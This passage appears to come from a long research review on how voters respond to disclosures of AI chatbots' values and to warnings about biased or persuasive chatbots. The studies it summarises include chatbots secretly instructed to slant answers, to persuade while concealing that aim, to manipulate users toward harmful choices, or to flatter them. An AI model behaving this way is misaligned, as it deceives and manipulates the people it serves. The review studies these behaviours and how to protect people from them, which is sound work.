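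In surveys, users of Switzerland's smartvote tool reported turnout almost 17 percentage points higher than non-users. The tool arrived in different cantons at different times, and *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021) compared actual election results as it spread and found no effect on turnout. Voters did split their ballots more often, picking candidates from several parties, and no particular party seemed to gain. This comparison avoids the problem that people who choose to use the tool may differ from those who don't, although it was not a randomised trial.

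Fewer studies have examined knowledge. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz found only four, with an average correlation of 0.09 between using a tool and knowing where parties stand, and they could not rule out a correlation of zero. The only randomised study of the four, *Do Online Voter Guides Empower Citizens*, involved over 1,000 Germans during the 2017 campaign and found a small positive effect on knowledge (0.13) but no sign of higher turnout.

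Germann and colleagues argue that earlier experiments were likely to miss real effects on vote choice. Many people who are invited to use a voting advice tool don't, and others use one without being invited. In one German experiment, 65 per cent of those invited used a tool, but so did 29 per cent of those not invited. If the tool changed users' behaviour by 10 percentage points, the two groups would differ by only 3.6 points, which is hard to detect in a small sample.

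Researchers usually measured the success of voting advice tools by counting how many people switched parties. This is a poor measure because good advice should make some people switch and persuade others to stay, and the two effects can cancel out. To detect them, researchers need to know what the tool told each person, and most earlier studies lacked this information.

Germann and colleagues collected this information in an experiment with 3,350 British voters before the 2024 election. Half had to complete WhoGetsMyVote to finish a paid survey. The others responded to the same 25 statements but never saw a result, so the researchers could calculate which party the tool would have ranked first for them. The table shows how much seeing the result changed people's views of their top-ranked party, on scales from 0 to 10:

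| Question about the top-ranked party | Immediately | Three days later | After the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close is it to you on policy? | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| How likely are you ever to vote for it? | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Right after using the tool, people were 3.7 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for their top-ranked party. The effect on the votes they later reported was 1.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. The effect was 6.7 points among people who had been undecided and almost zero among those who had already made up their minds. Turnout did not change. When the team analysed the same data with the older method of counting people who switched parties, the effects on party preference disappeared.

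This is by far the best evidence that voters can use a comparison of this kind. People changed their views of particular parties in line with their own results, and those who identified with a party did so as readily as those who didn't. They rightly gave the results limited weight, because a party's competence and its chances of winning matter too. In a parallel experiment with about 29,000 people who had found the public version of the tool themselves, the immediate effect on party preference was about half as large. Germann and colleagues suspect that these users were less attentive than the paid participants.

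But the experiment shows only that people moved towards the party that WhoGetsMyVote ranked first using summed differences, not that this party was really closest to them. If the tool had used straight-line distances, some of them would have seen another party at the top and might have moved towards that one just as readily. Selective response requires a good reason to change one's mind, and a ranking is a good reason only if the voter would accept the formula behind it.

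### From parties to AI systems

A party's position is a public commitment. Rivals and journalists can quote it back, and voters can punish the party at the next election for abandoning it. In 13 of the interviews by van Veggel and colleagues, politicians stressed that parties should write and submit their positions themselves. An AI company can also write a statement of its model's values, but the model may behave differently. The company does not stand for election, so voters can punish only the officials who bought the system or the party that promised to buy it.

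An AI system's positions are also less stable. A company can release an update the day after a voter completes the comparison, and the ranking may not apply to the new version. Even without an update, the measurement is much less certain than a party's written answer. In the invented entry described earlier, Model X's average on income differences ranged from 2.9 to 3.8 depending on the wording. System B beat System A by one point in total across five statements, so shifts of 0.9 points on two of them could reverse the result. A comparison tool for AI should report a tie in such cases.

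Chatbots often decline to take a side, and the distance formula would inflate their match scores if refusals counted as neutral answers. If a developer scored every refusal as a neutral 3, a model that refused all 25 questions would be at most two points from any voter on each statement, so its match would never fall below 50 per cent. It would look like a tolerable second choice for nearly everyone, although voters would have learned nothing about how it treats these issues in practice. If refusals were left out instead, two models' scores would cover different questions. The safest course is to report refusals separately, next to the match.

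The British results apply best to a person choosing a chatbot for their own use. That person can act on the ranking immediately, before its effect fades, and can choose again after the chatbot is updated. But they may not want the closest match. Someone who wants to test their opinions before an election could sensibly pick a chatbot that disagrees with them.

When the state buys a system for everyone, its closeness to one voter's values is an even weaker reason to prefer it. People vote for a party that shares their views because they want those views to become policy, but a chatbot at a benefits office is meant to explain the existing rules correctly to every claimant. Even a voter who campaigns to cut benefits has no reason to want a chatbot that discourages eligible people from applying. A better way to choose the system would be to compare its answers with the rules of the service and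 check whether claimants with different views and backgrounds get the same help.

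## What people do when shown an AI's values

The British voting advice experiment showed that a ranking of parties modestly affects what people do. Gao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about AI systems. They showed people their bar chart of GPT-4o's survey answers just before a writing exercise, to test whether people would then rely less on an AI writing assistant.

The researchers recruited 149 people, 73 in India and 76 in the United States, through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants. Each person wrote two texts of at least 50 words. One was about a favourite food or festival, and the other was either a text about a favourite celebrity or an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words in grey, which they could accept with the Tab key. The researchers measured reliance as the share of characters in the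 finished text that came from the AI.

| Group | People | Before writing | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chart | 40 | Answered the 15 survey questions | 0.364 |
| Chart first | 39 | Saw the AI's answers | 0.238 |
| Survey, then chart | 34 | Answered the questions, then saw the AI's answers | 0.297 |
| Comparison | 36 | Answered the questions, then saw the AI's answers beside their own | 0.322 |

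The AI-written share was about a third lower in the chart-first group than in the group with no chart. It was 0.357 against 0.510 in India and 0.113 against 0.219 in the United States. The chart-first group also wrote more personally. The researchers coded 60 per cent of its texts as including individual details, such as a small town's closely guarded cornbread recipe, compared with 39 per cent in the group with no chart.

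### How strong is the result?

Gao and colleagues report that seeing the AI's values reduced reliance by 20 per cent on average. This figure combines the three groups that saw a chart, whose reliance was 35, 18 and 12 per cent lower than in the group with no chart. Only the 35 per cent difference was statistically significant. A single test for any difference among the four groups gave a p-value of 0.127, which means differences this large would appear about 13 per cent of the time even if the chart had no effect.

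The significant result is also less reliable than it looks, because the researchers seem to have analysed each person's two texts as if two different people had written them. Their test has 156 degrees of freedom, which should be slightly fewer than the number of independent observations. The 158 texts would give 156, but the two groups contained only 79 people, who would give at most 77.

This matters because someone who leans on suggestions in one text will probably do so in the other. The test statistic, t, is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, and it came to 2.54. If the correlation between a person's two texts is ρ, the corrected value is:

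t = 2.54 / √(1 + ρ)

Because the researchers made three such comparisons, t must be at least about 2.17 to be significant. It falls below that if ρ is above about 0.37, and a ρ that high is quite plausible for two short texts that the same person wrote in one sitting.

The order of the tasks is a bigger problem. The group with no chart answered 15 questions about their values just before writing, whereas the chart-first group answered them afterwards. The chart may have made one group more independent, or the survey may have left the other group tired and readier to press Tab. The fairer comparison is between the group with no chart and the group that took the survey and then saw the chart, because they differed only in whether they saw the chart. Reliance was lower with the chart (0.297 against 0.364), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

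The similarity of the texts raises the same doubt. Gao and colleagues compared the texts using a standard measure on which identical texts score 1. The chart-first group's texts were less alike than those of the group with no chart (0.462 against 0.531), which they took as a sign of originality. But texts were more alike in the other two chart groups, who had taken a survey first (0.581 and 0.596), than in the group with no chart. If the chart itself encouraged originality, it should not have had the opposite effect in those two groups.

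### The values, or the idea of values?

Even if the chart did reduce reliance, people may not have been responding to its content. Doing so would have meant rejecting suggestions that reflected values they did not share, and there were few of those. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o compare all 21,557 suggestions with the 15 charted answers. More than 98 per cent of suggestions were neutral on how important religion and politics are in life. Leisure was the least neutral topic, with 35 per cent of suggestions supporting the charted answer, followed by family, with 30 per cent. Even then, a person writing about a favourite festival would rarely object to a phrase about spending time with family.

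The researchers never tested whether participants understood the chart. They expected it to work by teaching people that an AI can have values and biases, and people may have learned only that. If so, a chart with every answer reversed would have reduced reliance just as much. That general lesson could still be useful to someone who wants people to write in their own words, but a voter needs to know which values a system favours.

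One of the paper's analyses does hint that people responded selectively. Among people who saw a chart, those whose own answers differed more from the AI's relied on it less, mainly because of differences on social values. But the analysis did not control for country. Indian participants relied on the AI far more than Americans did (0.440 against 0.177 across all groups), so if their answers were also closer to GPT-4o's, nationality alone could explain the link.

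The researchers could check whether the chart explains this result without recruiting new participants. They already have survey answers from the group that saw no chart, but left them out of this analysis. If people in that group who differed more from GPT-4o also relied on it less, the chart cannot be the explanation.

### Why the comparison did not help

Gao and colleagues expected the side-by-side comparison to have the largest effect, since people often make sense of information by comparing it with themselves. Instead, it had the smallest. They suggest several reasons:

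- Putting the AI's answers next to a person's own may have made the AI seem more human, and so more trustworthy. Earlier studies had found that people rely more on AI that uses humanlike language.
- The chart alone may have upset people's assumptions about what the AI could do and made them doubt that it could speak for them.
- Participants may have felt that a row of bars oversimplified their values.
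- Nothing connected the bars to the task, so people may not have seen how an answer about religion mattered to an email about leave.

The experiment tested none of these four explanations, and there may be little to explain. The gap between the comparison group and the chart-first group could be due to chance, and the comparison group had also taken the survey before writing. The group that took the survey and then saw only the AI's answers had almost the same reliance as the comparison group (0.297 against 0.322). So these results are a weak reason to leave comparisons out of a tool for voters. Of the four explanations, the lack of connection to the task is the most useful, because a designer can fix it. For example, a profile for a vote on a benefits chatbot could show how the chatbot answers questions about benefits.

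### Do people notice a slant unaided?

A profile is most useful if people can't see a system's leanings for themselves, but Americans do report a slant when researchers ask them to look for one. Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers to the same political question, without naming the models that wrote them. They collected 180,126 judgements across 24 models and 30 topics, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The study's public dashboard is itself a value disclosure, based on readers' perceptions rather than a model's survey answers.

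Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats still saw a slant in models from seven of the eight companies. People perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated as close to neutral.

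These scores measure how answers look to readers, and a factually correct answer can look slanted. They also go out of date quickly. Hall wrote in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that when the team repeated the study in late summer 2025, people judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. Months later, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that people on the liberal and conservative sides of 20 issues approved almost equally of Grok 4.1's answers (0.61 and 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1). GPT 5.4's answers scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.60 with conservatives. The two teams used different questions and measures, so Grok may not have changed, but a voter who relied on the 2025 ranking could easily be wrong about the newer model.

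People detect bias much less reliably when nobody has told them to look for it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans chat with GPT-3.5 about obscure policies and a city budget. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to be liberal, conservative or neutral. When asked afterwards, 54 per cent of those who had used a slanted version said it was probably or definitely biased. That result is hard to distinguish from guessing, and interpreting it would also require knowing how many users of the neutral version thought theirs was biased.

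The slanted versions shifted opinions and budgets, and people who recognised the bias moved about as much as those who did not. The study was too small to rule out that noticing the bias made people slightly less susceptible to it. Those who noticed may also have differed from the rest, since researchers can't randomly assign people to notice bias.

The difference between the two studies is probably due largely to the task. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's participants could compare two answers side by side, which makes an omission easier to spot, but a chatbot's user normally sees only one. Users may be especially likely to miss a slant they agree with. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) found that both liberals and conservatives were less accurate at detecting media bias in statements that matched their politics. A profile could therefore be most informative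 for people who are happy with their chatbot's politics, although they have the least reason to look at one.

### Choosing a chatbot that shares one's politics

People use information about a chatbot's leanings when they have to choose one. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, offered 293 American adults two chatbots that could check news headlines. The menu listed example sources for each, such as the Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but didn't label either chatbot liberal or conservative. Among liberals, 88.8 per cent chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did three-quarters of moderates, while 64.2 per cent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

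Liberals and conservatives saw the same menu and chose differently, which is better evidence than the writing experiment that people respond to the content of a disclosure. But they already knew these news outlets. A bar showing that a model rates "respect for authority" at 2 out of 3 would not bring the same associations to mind.

The menu also had no balanced option, so we can tell from the choices which slant people preferred, but not whether they wanted one. Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate answers on disputed issues without knowing which model had written them. Answers that argued for a person's own side scored about 0.75, and answers for the other side scored below 0.5. Answers that gave one paragraph to each side scored 0.68 with conservatives and 0.69 with liberals, only slightly below answers for their own side. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval was 26 per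 cent lower for the balanced answer than for one on their own side. Hall similarly found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers higher in quality than slanted ones.

People who approve of a balanced answer may still choose a chatbot that isn't balanced. He and colleagues cite preliminary research in which Republican users of X tended to ask Grok, rather than the more neutral Perplexity, to check facts. Politics may not be the only reason, since the company that runs X also makes Grok. To find out which politics people want in a chatbot, researchers would have to offer them equally convenient left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced versions.

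After choosing a chatbot, people did not seem to use it any more carefully. On a five-point scale, trust in a true headline rose by 1.09 points when the chosen chatbot correctly labelled it true, and fell by 1.02 when the chatbot wrongly labelled it false. In a companion experiment, 412 people used both chatbots, and their political distance from a chatbot had little effect on how far they followed its verdicts. The main exception was a true headline that favoured the other side, which people were slower to accept from a chatbot they saw as politically distant.

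Participants who chose a chatbot by its politics could also give up some accuracy without knowing it. The left-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 88 to 91 per cent of true headlines and the right-leaning one 80 to 86 per cent, but the menu did not show accuracy. A value profile would also lack this information unless it came with test results on factual questions.

### When an AI describes the user's values

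Voters who want to compare a profile with their own values first have to state those values, usually in a questionnaire. A chatbot that has talked to someone for months could try to infer them instead. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) explored how people react to this. Twenty people messaged a chatbot for a month. In a two-hour interview, they then saw an AI's map of what mattered to them, its attempts to answer questions as they would, and its explanation of their values.

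Thirteen of the 20 participants came away convinced that AI can understand human values. Some liked seeing themselves from the outside, but others complained that the AI read too much into passing remarks or missed cultural nuances. It predicted their answers to a standard values questionnaire with only moderate accuracy, tending to overestimate how much they valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

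Such an error could distort a comparison. If an AI underestimated a religious voter's attachment to tradition, a secular chatbot would look like a closer match than it was, and a voter who found the portrait convincing might not correct it. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of someone to mislead them. With 20 participants and no comparison group, the study can't show how common such misplaced confidence would be, but it does give a good reason for a voting tool to ask people about their values directly, or at least let them edit what an AI has inferred.

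### The experiment nobody has run

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that showed voters a profile of an AI's values before they made an electoral choice. The nearest work is on chatbots as advisers. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) examines whether chatbots can help people find the party closest to their own views, so voters learn about the parties rather than the AI.

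The missing experiment would randomly give voters a true profile, a false one or none. For example, a city's residents might vote on whether its advice line should adopt a chatbot that tends to favour higher taxes. Residents given the false profile would read that it favours lower taxes. Everyone would get the same information about cost and accuracy. Researchers would ask residents for their own views on tax several weeks earlier, to avoid the task-order problem in the writing experiment.

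The invented figures below show the percentage of people who would vote to adopt the chatbot. The first figure in each pair is for people who favour higher taxes, and the second is for people who favour lower taxes. For simplicity, the two groups are the same size, and people prefer a chatbot that shares their view.

| Profile | If voters respond to the content | If voters only become warier |
|---|---|---|
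| None | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| True (favours higher taxes) | 60 and 40 | 40 and 40 |
| False (favours lower taxes) | 40 and 60 | 40 and 40 |

If voters respond to the content, average support stays at 50 per cent in all three groups, and a researcher looking only at the average would conclude that the profile had no effect. If voters only become warier, average support drops by 10 points, which could be mistaken for success. The writing experiment's main result is a similar shift in an average, so it doesn't show whether people read carefully or just became suspicious.

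It would be wrong to give voters a false profile just before a binding vote. Researchers could use false profiles in a private choice, such as which of two chatbots to use for a week, and tell participants the truth well before the vote. They would then vary only whether people received the true profile in the binding vote. The private stage would also test whether people can judge a profile's reliability, because some might notice during the week that the chatbot did not behave as described.

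Detecting a shift from 50 to 60 per cent would take roughly 400 people in each of the table's six cells, or 2,400 in total. An experiment of this size is feasible. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot built for the study, and 2,566 of them completed the final survey. Detecting a shift of 5 points would take about 1,560 people per cell, or some 9,400 in total, slightly fewer than took part in the study of perceived slant.

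The same field experiment suggests that a week of ordinary use would reveal little about a chatbot's politics. Velez and colleagues secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue about universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over five weeks, only a third of these participants had a conversation that mentioned it. Researchers would have to set people some political tasks, such as asking the chatbot to explain a tax proposal, to give them a fair chance of spotting a false profile.

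Participants should also take a comprehension test before they choose. As in the fairness surveys, a difference between those who pass and those who fail would not prove that understanding caused it. To test whether it did, researchers could give a randomly chosen half of the participants a short lesson on how to read the profile. If their choices then followed the profile's content more closely than the other half's, better comprehension would be the most likely reason.

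## What people do when told a chatbot is biased or trying to persuade them

People who see a chart of a model's general values have to work out for themselves how those values might affect a particular conversation. Researchers have also tested more direct warnings that people are talking to an AI, that it is politically biased, or that someone has instructed it to change their minds. They usually measure the persuasion effect, which is how much a person's stated attitude changes from before a message or conversation to after it. Some of these warnings cut the effect by half or more, but there is much less evidence that they make people discount bad arguments more than good ones.

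### Labels that identify an AI

European Union law already requires the simplest of these disclosures. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people to make sure people know from the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Article 50*, which gives the official text, includes an exception for cases where this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The notice should help people "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly", according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. But a company can comply without disclosing a chatbot's goal, instructions or political slant.

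In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label of this kind on 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom. Each person discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign for the policy. They had instructed the chatbot to win people over with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that this was its aim. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and only the disclosure varied:

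| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| An "AI-generated" label, on a card before the chat and a banner during it | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

The label on its own made no practical difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of those who saw the label, 97.8 per cent recalled it correctly afterwards, so they had not overlooked it. It probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In every group, including the one with no disclosure, 98 to 99 per cent said so. Nearly 30 per cent of the group with no disclosure also recalled seeing a label, although they had not been shown one.

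An earlier experiment suggests that a label can fail to make a message less persuasive even when it tells people something new. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest read nothing about the author. Only 31 per cent of the people without a label thought that an AI was the author, so the AI label told many people something new, and 94.6 per cent of those who saw it believed it. Yet the message was almost equally persuasive with the AI label and with no label, with a difference of 0.1 points and a margin of error of about 1.8. People also judged the message to be just as accurate when it had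 the AI label.

Ignoring the label may have been sensible, because AI authorship is a weak reason to reject an argument, especially when the label describes the AI as an expert. Older participants were somewhat less persuaded by a message labelled as AI than by the same message labelled as human, but it is hard to say that their response was better. Labels could still be useful where people might mistake an AI for a person, such as on social media, but neither experiment tested that.

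### Revealing the chatbot's goal

The third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was told much more. Their card stated that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion" and to hide that aim, named the position it would argue for, and quoted its instructions. This roughly halved the persuasion effect, and the estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies.

These people continued the conversation, writing slightly more messages than the group with no disclosure (3.4 on average, against 3.0), and they reported arguing more with the chatbot in their heads. They found it more manipulative but were not noticeably angrier. They also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. Their judgement was well founded, because the campaign's chatbot had instructions to conceal its purpose. Voters have to make a similar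 judgement when they decide whom to hold responsible for an AI system.

The card disclosed the goal, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide something might make people suspicious whatever its goal is. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also note that a dishonest campaign could misreport its chatbot's purpose, so they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They suggest as a model the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to identify political adverts and name the sponsor but don't cover chatbots.

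A general warning may make people more careful even if they don't know a particular chatbot's goal. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Participants then talked with a chatbot that argued with them, GPT-4.1 about housing in one experiment and Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political topics in the other.

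In the Grok experiment, another group read the general warning and were also told which side the chatbot would take. The general warning reduced the shift in attitudes by 3.2 points, and the warning that also gave the chatbot's side reduced it by 3.5. The extra information therefore seemed to add nothing, but the experiment was too small to be sure. Judging by the reported test of the difference, it could have made the warning about 3 points more or less effective.

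Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut the persuasion effect by 48 per cent across both experiments. When they combined the results in points instead of percentages, warnings reduced the shift by 2.1 points, compared with an average shift of 8.4 points among people who saw no warning, a reduction of about a quarter. The two averages weight the experiments differently, so neither is clearly right, but warnings reduced persuasion by either measure.

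### Flagging manipulation as it happens

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that shows people which of a chatbot's replies to distrust, which a warning before the conversation can't do. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on an everyday topic. The participants didn't know that the chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

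After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked every reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and described the goal it might serve. People with the ordinary chat window shifted 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while those who saw the notice and tags shifted 3.3 points, or 78 per cent less.

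These people challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6 per cent of their messages. They disputed what it had said in 28.4 per cent, and showed no resistance at all in 40.5 per cent. A disclosure can apparently protect people even if they keep chatting politely, so researchers should not judge its effect only by how much users protest.

The flags were unrealistically accurate, though. The researchers had the chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply and based the flag on that choice, so they didn't have to detect manipulation. When they used an AI system to identify the tactics from the text alone, it hardly agreed with human reviewers, who agreed only moderately with each other. A real detector would sometimes flag honest advice. The experiment included only manipulative chatbots, so it couldn't test whether people would recognize a false alarm or reject good advice because of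 it.

### Opposite warnings about the same chatbot

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested something close to false alarms about chatbot bias. The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one of their misconceptions with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had told ChatGPT to argue for the consensus among academic economists and to stay truthful.

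Before the conversation, one group saw no message and another read a general note that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed against their own party. Republicans read that the data included a lot of left-leaning material from universities and the mainstream media, while Democrats read that it included a lot of right-leaning material from cable news and X.

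One of these two groups also read about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans learned that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. The facts and photographs were real, but the researchers showed each party's supporters only the facts likely to alarm them.

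On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no message. Among those who read the strongest message, it fell by 0.86 points. The message therefore reduced persuasion by:

1 − 0.86 / 1.20 ≈ 28 per cent

The margin of error runs from 16 to 40 per cent. The version without Altman cut persuasion by 23 per cent. The strongest message also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent.

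People responded strongly, but their response didn't depend on whether the message gave them good reason to be cautious. Democrats and Republicans read opposite things about the same system, which couldn't both be true of its overall lean. If tests such as Rozado's are correct and most chatbots lean left, Republicans had somewhat better grounds for caution. Yet the message affected Democrats at least as much, although the difference between the parties could easily be due to chance.

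People also discounted arguments that the supposed bias could not explain. For example, a Republican who supports rent control and has just read that ChatGPT leans left should, if anything, find its argument against rent control more credible, because the policy is more popular on the left. But the messages still reduced persuasion when DiGiuseppe and Robison took account of whether a misconception fitted the person's party. As a result, people on both sides kept more beliefs that most economists reject.

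The readers may have reacted reasonably, since someone who can't check an economic argument has some reason to be warier of a source that may be biased against their side. Much of the fault lay in the messages, which gave each party only part of the information. Even careful readers can't respond selectively to a one-sided warning unless they know what it leaves out.

The transcripts suggest that people who had read the strongest message argued more but still listened to ChatGPT. They wrote more, and an AI judge that compared pairs of transcripts rated them as more argumentative but found little sign that they dismissed ChatGPT's points out of hand. The researchers interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which people reason to defend their side. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants also argued more after a warning, and that warning was true. Counterarguing is therefore poor evidence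 that people are weighing a claim fairly.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's general note about bias had no detectable effect, which seems to conflict with the success of Orchinik and Rand's general warning. The wording may explain the difference. The note described unintended flaws and advised people to treat AI systems as "helpful tools", whereas the warning raised the possibility of deliberate manipulation. People may discount a source much more for bad intentions than for honest mistakes. The topics also differed, since one team tried to correct factual beliefs and the other mostly tried to shift political attitudes.

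### Whether distrust spread

A good warning should lower trust in the chatbot it describes without making people distrust AI systems that don't deserve it. Orchinik and Rand's warning came closest to this. Trust in generative AI overall fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be due to chance, and the true fall is unlikely to be more than about 2.4 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants felt 5 points colder towards the chatbot after learning its goal, but the study's main outcomes concerned only that chatbot and its campaign, so they can't show whether the distrust spread to other AI systems.

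The partisan messages did have wider effects. General trust in AI chatbots fell slightly, by 0.1 standard deviations, and people became less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again (down 0.2). People who read the strongest message were also less supportive of politicians using AI to gather information on policy (down 0.24). This last finding is the most relevant to voters, because a partisan message mostly about one company's product made people less favourable to a public use of AI in general, although it contained no information about the systems politicians would use or how they would use them.

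The interface that flagged manipulation reduced trust in the manipulative chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 7, belief in the chatbot's good intentions averaged 3.5 with the flags and 5.0 without them. General trust in AI fell in both groups, but the researchers measured it again only after telling everyone that the chatbot had manipulated them, so the flags probably didn't cause most of the fall. Only the belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had seen the flags.

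A warning can also lower trust in a chatbot without reducing its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong". Those who saw it trusted the chatbot a little less and considered it less objective. But they remained about as convinced that they had been in the right, and they were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

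Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through feelings, such as a sense of being understood, which the banner did not change. People may also accept that chatbots flatter other users but doubt that it is happening to them. A developer who tested this banner only by asking about trust would have thought it worked.

### Protection or a way to discredit a source?

A hopeful interpretation of this evidence is that disclosure protects people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, Orchinik and Rand, and Smith and colleagues all used chatbots instructed to change people's minds, and people who learned of this danger changed their minds less. Withholding such information would leave them easier to manipulate.

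A more pessimistic interpretation is that disclosure helps partisans discredit accurate sources. A party that dislikes what chatbots tell people about trade or immigration could warn its supporters that the chatbots are biased, citing only facts. An official value profile would provide more of these facts. If a model leans left on taxation and right on immigration, opposing parties could cite the same profile to call it left-wing or right-wing.

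Both readings could be right, because people may trust any source less after a warning. That would protect them from a dishonest chatbot but also make an honest one less helpful. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that, on average, AI was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. A warning that weakened both effects equally would not make people better at telling true claims from false ones.

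The best sign that people can respond to a chatbot's evidence even when they know it is trying to persuade them comes from *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). In the study, an AI argued with people who believed a conspiracy theory. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version and by 9.1 points among people who knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Belief fell by only 3.8 points when the AI was told to persuade without facts or reasoning, so people seem to have responded mainly to the evidence.

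However, only 132 people received the warning. The researchers estimated a probability of 97 per cent or higher that the warning left at least half of the effect intact, so a halving like the one in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment is unlikely. But the experiment could have missed a smaller cut. A 28 per cent cut, like the one the partisan messages caused, would be about 3 points here, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 to 7 points or more. Costello and colleagues also did not warn people about the AI that argued without facts, so their results can't show whether a warning weakens poor arguments more than good ones.

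To separate the two readings, researchers would need to test the same warning on accurate and misleading arguments in one experiment. None of these studies of warnings did so. The invented figures below show how far people might move towards the chatbot's position, in points out of 100:

| Chatbot's argument | No warning | Warning, if people become more discerning | Warning, if people discount everything |
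|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| Misleading | 12 | 4 | 6 |

A warning could make people more discerning, or it could make them discount every argument. A researcher who tested only misleading arguments would see a large reduction in their effect either way, and might conclude that the warning works. Testing accurate arguments too makes the two cases easy to tell apart. If people become more discerning, the warning reduces the effect of misleading arguments by 7 points more than the effect of accurate ones, whereas if they discount everything, it reduces both equally.

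Four groups of 500 people, or 2,000 in all, would be enough for such an experiment to show a 7-point difference almost certainly. With about 500 people per group, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured the effect of their disclosure to within about 2.4 points. At the same precision, the difference between two such effects would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points (2.4 × √2).

Researchers should also vary whether the warning is true, as the proposed voting experiment does with its profiles. For instance, they could tell some users of a left-leaning chatbot that it leans right. If false warnings reduced persuasion as much as true ones, whoever issued warnings would have considerable power over which sources people believe, and voters would need someone independent to check the warnings.

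Many questions in a value profile have no accurate answer. For those, researchers could instead compare how voters respond to arguments that follow the disclosed slant and arguments that go against it. Someone who learns that a chatbot leans left has reason to be warier of its case for higher taxes than of its case against rent control. A voter who discounts both equally has understood that the chatbot is biased but has not used the direction of the bias, which is the main thing a slant score discloses.

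## Relying on endorsements and ratings instead of reading the profile

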